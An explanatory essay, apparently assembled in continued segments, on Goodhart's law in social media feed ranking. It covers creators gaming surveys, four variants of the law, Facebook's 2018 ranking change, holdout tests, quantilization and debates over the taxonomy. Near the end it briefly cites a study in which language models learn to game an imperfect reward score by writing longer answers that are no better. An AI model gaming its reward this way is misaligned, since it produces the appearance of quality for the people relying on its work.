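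In Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), Altman explains that OpenAI needed its computing power for automated researchers. Wellbeing did come into a related decision not to move Sora into ChatGPT, which Altman said could encourage addictive behaviour. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any wellbeing poll, so outsiders can't tell whether Sora was passing the company's test.

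### Can creators game a survey?

Surveys should be harder for creators to game than likes, because the platform chooses whom to ask. A company with 200 employees can have all of them like a post within ten minutes. If the platform surveys one viewer in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that it will ask none of them.

Part of this protection disappears when a model fills in the missing answers. If satisfied viewers tend to like a video and watch it to the end, the model will learn to predict satisfaction from likes and completed views. The 200 likes then count again, this time as evidence of satisfaction. A creator can also get people to finish a video they don't enjoy by holding back the answer to a question until the last ten seconds. Creators can therefore influence the predictions without reaching anyone who fills in the survey.

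Creators can also ask for good ratings. A post that says "If the app asks, give us five stars" is engagement bait aimed at a survey, and a platform would have to keep looking for such posts, as Facebook did with posts that begged for likes.

Creators who try to please their audience are a harder problem, because surveys are supposed to encourage this. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference left the amount of hostility towards the reader's opponents roughly unchanged. A political party whose posts reach mainly its own supporters would therefore have little reason to stop attacking its rivals. The Polish party that had moved to 80% negative posts might have kept most of them, but it would have had less reason to write posts that only provoke angry replies from the other side, since those readers would say they did not want to see them.

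Nobody seems to have published a test of how creators respond to a survey-based ranking. Milli and colleagues rearranged tweets that had already been written, so creators had no chance to adapt. A trial on 1% of users would give creators little reason to change what they post. To find out how they respond, a platform would have to use the new ranking for most of the audience of some creators, perhaps in a single country or language, and track what those creators posted over the next several months.

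## How can one tell which variant is at work, and what repairs each?

A company whose only problem is a noisy survey doesn't need an expensive trial that changes the ranking for most of some creators' audience. Surveying more people reduces noise, but it won't stop creators from asking for five stars. Hiding the formula from creators won't help if comments never made anyone happier. The measure rises in all four variants, but they behave differently when somebody changes one thing at a time.

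| Variant | Signature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The goal rises less than the measure, and the gap shrinks as the measure improves | Score the chosen posts again with a second measure whose errors are independent |
| Extremal | Harm is concentrated at the top of the scale | Give random groups several strengths of the same change (a dose-response test) |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together in surveys, but a randomized rise in the measure doesn't raise the goal | Keep a random group on the old ranking for a long time and compare |
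| Adversarial | Damage grows as creators adapt, and is absent when the pool of posts is fixed | Rank old posts with the new formula, or randomize what creators are told or rewarded for |

### Noise and extremes

A company can find out how much of a high score is noise by scoring the selected posts again. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one measure and estimating the true value with another whose errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the company picks the top 1% of posts by a score in which the noise varies as widely as the goal. Those posts average 3.8 on the score. If a fresh panel of readers then rates them, the errors that raised their scores don't recur, and the ratings average 1.9. With a better score, of reliability 0.72, the two averages would be 3.1 and 2.3. The gap shrinks, as it should if noise is the cause.

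This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the formula and the panel both overrate provocative posts, and this shared error makes up half of the error variance in each. The panel's ratings would then average 2.8, and the company would greatly underestimate how much it had lost to noise.

Detecting extremal Goodhart requires comparing more than two groups. In the invented curve from earlier, G = x − x²/20, x is hours a week and G is wellbeing. People who spend 4, 8, 12 and 16 hours gain 3.2, 4.8, 4.8 and 3.2 units. A company that compared only 8 hours with 12, or 4 with 16, would find no difference and might conclude that hours don't matter. Comparing all four groups would show that wellbeing rises and then falls.

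Heavy-tailed noise can produce the same pattern as extremal Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that if the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. But independent noise can't push the chosen posts below the pool's average, so if they fall below it, the company needs another explanation.

### Random assignment

Surveys alone can't reveal causal Goodhart, so the company has to raise the measure for a random group and see whether the goal follows.

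The comparison may have to last a long time, as YouTube's experience with tabloid videos suggests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives a similar example, a feature that cuts annoying notifications. Daily minutes dip at first, but users later become more satisfied and more likely to stay. A holdout group that keeps the old version for a year or more would reveal this. According to the commentary, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter.

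### Creators and the pool of posts

A holdout can't measure all the effects of a new formula, because users in the holdout still see posts by creators who are writing for that formula. In the earlier example of 100 pages, 20 of them angry, the new formula gives angry posts six times the views of calm ones, and 20 calm pages then turn angry. To show the size of the problem, the table gives the angry share of views under each formula, before and after those pages change.

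| | Posts from before the change | Posts from after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 20% | 40% |
| New formula | 60% | 80% |

A small test before launch uses the old posts and shows the angry share of the feed rising 40 points, from 20% to 60%. A holdout after launch uses the new posts and also shows a 40-point difference, from 40% to 80%. Users' feeds actually went from 20% to 80% angry, so both tests miss the 20 points that came from creators' adaptation. The holdout group's feed rose from 20% to 40% angry under an unchanged formula, which suggests adaptation. An election could have the same effect, so the company would also need to look at countries where it had not launched the new formula.

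The company can separate the two effects more directly by running the new formula on last year's posts. Any damage that appears comes from selection, because last year's creators could not have known about the formula. The test works best for measuring changes in the mix of posts people see, since nobody can ask last year's readers how a different feed would have made them feel.

Trials with browser extensions hold the pool of posts nearly fixed, so they miss adaptation almost completely. Even if all 6,657 people who had a new algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used one platform with 200 million American users, a page with 100,000 American followers would have only about three followers in the trial. Stray and colleagues say their design measures only the first-order effects of seeing different content. They think creators' incentives could matter even more than users' influence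 on one another, and they expect a platform-wide launch to reduce polarization by more than their trial did. Adaptation would then work in the platform's favour, but their trial has no data on whether it would help or hurt.

To study adaptation, a company has to randomize creators. It could send a random half an accurate guide to the formula, or stop paying a random half for replies, and then count what each half posts. Manheim notes that assigning different measures or weights to different groups makes it possible to evaluate them later. But news spreads quickly among creators, and those who have the guide may take reach from those who don't, which exaggerates the difference. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, add that experiments on creators interfere with the experiments platforms already run on users.

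Randomizing whole languages or countries avoids most of this. In 2018, Facebook extended its penalty for engagement bait to other languages in stages. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared pages in languages that had the penalty with pages in languages that did not yet have it.

### The Facebook record

The next table applies these tests to what is known about the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

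| Known fact | Variants that predict it | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Many users said in summer 2018 that their feeds had got worse | Regressional, extremal, adversarial | The same survey among users who kept the old ranking |
| Comments fell more slowly, but no effect on wellbeing is known | Causal, though the change may also have worked | Wellbeing answers from the tests before launch |
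| Angry reactions were concentrated on misinformation and toxic posts | Extremal, adversarial | What the same pages posted before reactions counted |
| Some posts scored as much as a billion | Extremal, or noise with a heavy tail | Readers' ratings of posts at each level of score |
| Less weight on predicted reshare chains reduced false content | Extremal, adversarial | Whether the effect came at once or grew over months |
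| Parties and publishers said they had turned to attacks and outrage | Adversarial | Counts of the same pages' posts before and after January 2018 |
| People used single-character comments to push posts up the feed | Adversarial | None |

The tests of reshare chains are the best evidence that part of the damage came from selection. Hagey and Horwitz call them "early tests", and they came before Facebook changed how it ranked civic and health posts. If the tests covered a small share of users, as such tests normally do, creators had little reason to respond, so false content must have declined because the system selected differently from much the same posts. Reshared posts that reach strangers also differ in kind from those that reach friends, which fits a change of regime.

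Creators probably added to the damage. A data scientist wrote in April 2019 that "political operatives and publishers" had told Facebook they relied more on negativity and sensationalism because of changes favouring reshares. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Central and Eastern Europe at the Woodrow Wilson Center, had heard from many parties in the region that the change made it harder to reach their own supporters. The motive is the same in both accounts, but nobody has published a count of posts, so we don't know how much creators changed what they posted.

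Facebook may already have data that could show which variant was at work. It cut the value of the "angry" reaction in several steps between 2018 and 2020. If it recorded how much misinformation people saw at each step, it has a rough dose-response series, though other changes happened during that period. It also reduced the weight on reshare chains in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before Stepanov proposed doing so more widely. Researchers could compare what pages posted in those countries and in similar ones, although Facebook did not pick the countries at random.

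The record contains the least evidence about the causal variant. The known results of Facebook's tests cover visits, comments, time and revenue. A ranking that got people to comment would have passed those tests whether or not it made them happier.

### Better and combined measures

The direct repair for noise is a better measure, or several measures whose errors differ. If the goal and the noise contribute equally to a measure's variance, its reliability is 0.5. Averaging two such measures with independent errors raises this to 0.67, and averaging four raises it to 0.8. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging two gives only 0.57, and adding more can never raise reliability above 0.67. X's sixty predicted responses may therefore help much less than their number suggests, since one provocative post can raise predicted replies, reposts and time spent all at once. Manheim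 warns that extra measures do little if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when a school tests more subjects but pupils cheat in every exam.

It is tempting to give the most weight to the behaviour that best indicates value. Milli, Pierson and Garg prove that this is wrong when some behaviours are harder to predict than others. In their model, a behaviour's *value-faithfulness* is how much more likely people are to show it towards the better of two items. For the user, the best weight on each behaviour is proportional to

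value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction.

Suppose a good survey rating has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a variance of 3, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The rating gets a weight of 0.3 and the like a weight of 1. The like is a less faithful sign of value, but it should get more than three times the weight because the company can predict it much better.

One test of weights that allow for noise used data on roughly 70 million links from Facebook. It counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". Weights calculated from one month of 2017 were then used to rank the next month's links. The weights that allowed for noise delivered more value than weights that ignored it, and more than Facebook's own formula, which counted every emoji as five likes. They also put less misinformation and better websites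 at the top, although they were not designed to. But "love" is itself only a measure of value, and the links already existed, so creators could not respond to the new weights.

### Caps, and choosing at random among good options

The simplest repair for extremal Goodhart is to stop giving credit beyond the range where the measure works. In the earlier example, the argument about parking outscored the grandmother's birthday because a few people wrote 40 long comments. If Facebook had counted one significant comment per person and five people had taken part, the argument would have scored 107 points instead of 632, below the birthday's 330. But a long conversation between two old friends would then count for no more than a short one. Limits can also become targets. Manheim cites the limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible.

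*Quantilization*, a less familiar repair, picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking those with the highest scores. If a fraction b of the pool is bad, then at most b/q of the top fraction q can be bad, even if every bad post is in it. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, 1% were arguments between strangers. Choosing at random from the top 40% limits arguments to 2.5% of the feed and gives an average goal value of 0.95, compared with −0.96 for choosing the 51 posts with the most comments. The guarantee is weak for a system as selective as X's. If X picks 50 posts from 3,000, the share of bad posts in the feed can be up to 60 times their share in the pool.

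*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, explains that this should work because "typical" options are safe from extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard leads away from them.

A platform can lose surprisingly little by giving up a little of the measure. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers a user two items in each round, and the user takes the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and enough to a few fans to bring the average across all users to zero. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that user.

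When the platform shows two popular items, the user takes one 84% of the time. When it shows one popular item and one niche item, an ordinary user takes one only 76% of the time. If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing those items, so it never learns who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues instead propose starting with one item of each type and going back to popular items once the user's choices make them less likely to be a fan than at the start. Most users aren't fans and take the niche item 9% of the time, so their trial usually ends after the first round and lasts 1.1 rounds on average. The next table gives the results when fans are very rare.

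| How far ahead the platform looks | Engagement | Users' average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One round | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| About 10 rounds | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| About 100 rounds | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Engagement misses the gain because an item that a user takes once counts the same whether it was worth 1 or 999. A second policy, which doesn't require knowing what the items are worth, had similar results in simulations where few people liked niche items.

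Almost the whole gain goes to the fans, and ordinary users lose slightly. A company that looked at the typical user would think the engagement-maximizing policy was better. The model also leaves out clickbait and regret, because people in it always choose the item that is best for them. Still, it shows that a company shouldn't assume a policy with 99.9% of the maximum engagement has 99.9% of the maximum benefit.

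### Testing before adoption

For causal Goodhart, the repair is the same as the test. A company should find out whether raising the measure raises the goal before it tells its engineers to raise the measure. In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposed a similar requirement. Platforms would continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. They would also disclose the inputs and weights of their recommendation systems, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

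The last requirement addresses employees' incentives, which a holdout does not change. The institute's later commentary found that companies often tie employees' rewards closely to engagement.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) defines long-term value as outcomes in line with users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". This is a sensible goal, but a company would have to measure it with surveys or behaviour, and the earlier problems with both would return, though less severely if the company checked the figure only once a year.

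Long tests are also hard for small companies. As calculated earlier, detecting the wellbeing effect that Facebook could have hoped for takes about 17,400 survey answers in each group. If one user in ten answers, the holdout needs 174,000 people. That is a tiny share of Facebook's users, but 17% of the users on a platform with a million.

### Secrecy, rotation and signals that are hard to fake

A secret formula is hard for creators to write for, but Manheim points out that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded and work out why. Exam boards deal with this by writing new questions every year, though pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage. A platform could likewise rotate its weights, or choose some of them at random after creators have posted. Creators may then find the results arbitrary and unfair, and honest ones learn less about what readers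 want.

Manheim also suggests the easier precaution of imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. This helps only if the company acts on what it finds. Facebook, for example, kept the extra weight on emoji reactions for years after an employee's early warning.

A measure built on signals that are hard to fake lasts longer than one that relies on secrecy. In the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, the effort creators put into faking a behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the difficulty of faking it. If good survey ratings are ten times as hard to fake as likes, creators will put a tenth of the effort into faking them at the same weight. The dating app Hinge has an unusually robust signal of this kind because it asks users whether they met in person and how the date went, and a clever profile can influence the answers only so much.

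### Repairs that make another variant worse

Answers to Hinge's question are hard to fake partly because it concerns a rare event that happens away from the app, but that rarity also means the company gets few answers. Shifting weight from likes to a signal like this reduces adversarial Goodhart but adds noise. Milli and colleagues find the same tradeoff in theory. When behaviours differ in noise or in how easy they are to fake, the weights that are best for users and those that best discourage gaming are not the same.

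Adding randomness has a similar drawback. In their model, suppose two creators' items differ in value by 1 and the company scores each item with an error whose SD is 1. The better item then ranks first 76% of the time. If the company raises the SD to 3, each creator puts 58% less effort into tricks, because tricks are less likely to decide the outcome, but the better item ranks first only 59% of the time.

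Quantilization wastes good information if noise is the only problem. With a reliability of 0.5, the top 1% of posts have an average goal value of 1.9, but a random choice from the top 10% averages only 1.2. Creators can also weaken quantilization's guarantee. If someone adds 10,000 arguments to the pool of 100,000 posts in the earlier example, arguments go from 1% to 10% of the pool, and the limit on their share of the feed rises tenfold.

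The opposite approach helps against adversaries but invites extremal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing a measure so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have almost no influence over which option wins. Garrabrant says that this is not a good plan, but that it is all he has. If a platform ranked posts only by how many of a user's friends had shared them, strangers would find the ranking hard to manipulate, but feeds would consist largely of petitions and news of deaths.

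Keeping weights secret conflicts with outside scrutiny. Knight-Georgetown wants platforms to publish their weights, which would let researchers check them but also let creators exploit them, as they did on X. Publishing audited holdout results seems more valuable, because those results concern the goal, while the weights show only what the company rewards and help creators more than anyone else.

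### Do the four categories hold up?

People who try to use the classification often disagree about where a case belongs. In one online exercise on how seeking other people's agreement can go wrong, a writer tried to classify the mistake of treating agreement from people one has power over as a sign of being right. He chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal. A commenter gave an empty email inbox as an example of the regressional variant. An empty inbox suggests that someone has dealt with their messages, but not if a filter deleted them all.

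The inbox is a case of causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test. People who have empty inboxes without such a filter have probably dealt with their mail, so an empty inbox misleads only when somebody intervenes to produce it. Sometimes no test is available. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that learn from an imperfect score, treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a model can learn to write longer answers that are no better. In the study's data, this would have been indistinguishable from noise.

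The border between regressional and extremal can also seem like only a matter of degree. *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and extrapolation, which goes beyond it. The border then depends on what data a company has. For example, twelve hours of use a week is extremal if the data cover only light users, but not if they cover everyone.

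The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height remains as good a measure as it ever was, and choosing by it merely gives imperfect results. This objection is largely right about the selection of posts. But in product tests, noise makes a company overestimate its progress, and mass producers of posts benefit from noise, so a practical classification has reason to keep the regressional variant.

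The author also complains that "adversarial" is too broad, since a rule can mislead agents in several ways. It may give its highest reward to the wrong thing, or it may have a step that distorts behaviour nearby, as a tax threshold does. Facebook's rule that a comment became "significant" at five tokens created such a step. Alternatively, an agent may corrupt the information that the company relies on. Manheim replied, much as in his paper with Garrabrant, that failures involving several agents are also single-agent failures. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, and the other three describe how the measure diverged from the goal. BuzzFeed's list about white people would count as both adversarial and extremal.

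*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz's write-up of ideas developed at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead classifies failures by the company's mistaken beliefs. A company may be wrong about the *structure* (what causes what), the *function* (how much one thing changes another) or the *randomness* (how errors are distributed). Facebook would have made a structural error if it thought that comments caused wellbeing when friendship caused both, and a functional error if it valued the thousandth comment as much as the first. It would have made an error about randomness if it ignored the possibility of scores in the billions.

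Each error can also arise because the company learned the wrong thing, because the world changed afterward, or because the company's own action changed the world. Mateusz classifies adversarial Goodhart as a change in the world between learning and acting. But Poland's political parties changed their posts because Facebook had changed its ranking, so their case fits the company's own action at least as well. He also places regressional Goodhart under structure, because an action can raise the measure directly rather than by way of the goal. But Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model contains no action, only a choice among existing states.

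The categories in his typology are also hard to separate. One of his examples of a functional error is the old belief that light drinkers are healthier than non-drinkers. Much of that pattern disappears once researchers account for the many non-drinkers who used to drink heavily. But the researchers' mistake was about why some people don't drink, which is a question of structure. The finding that teenagers do best with moderate social media use is similarly hard to classify, and under either classification the remedy is an experiment that randomly changes their hours of use.
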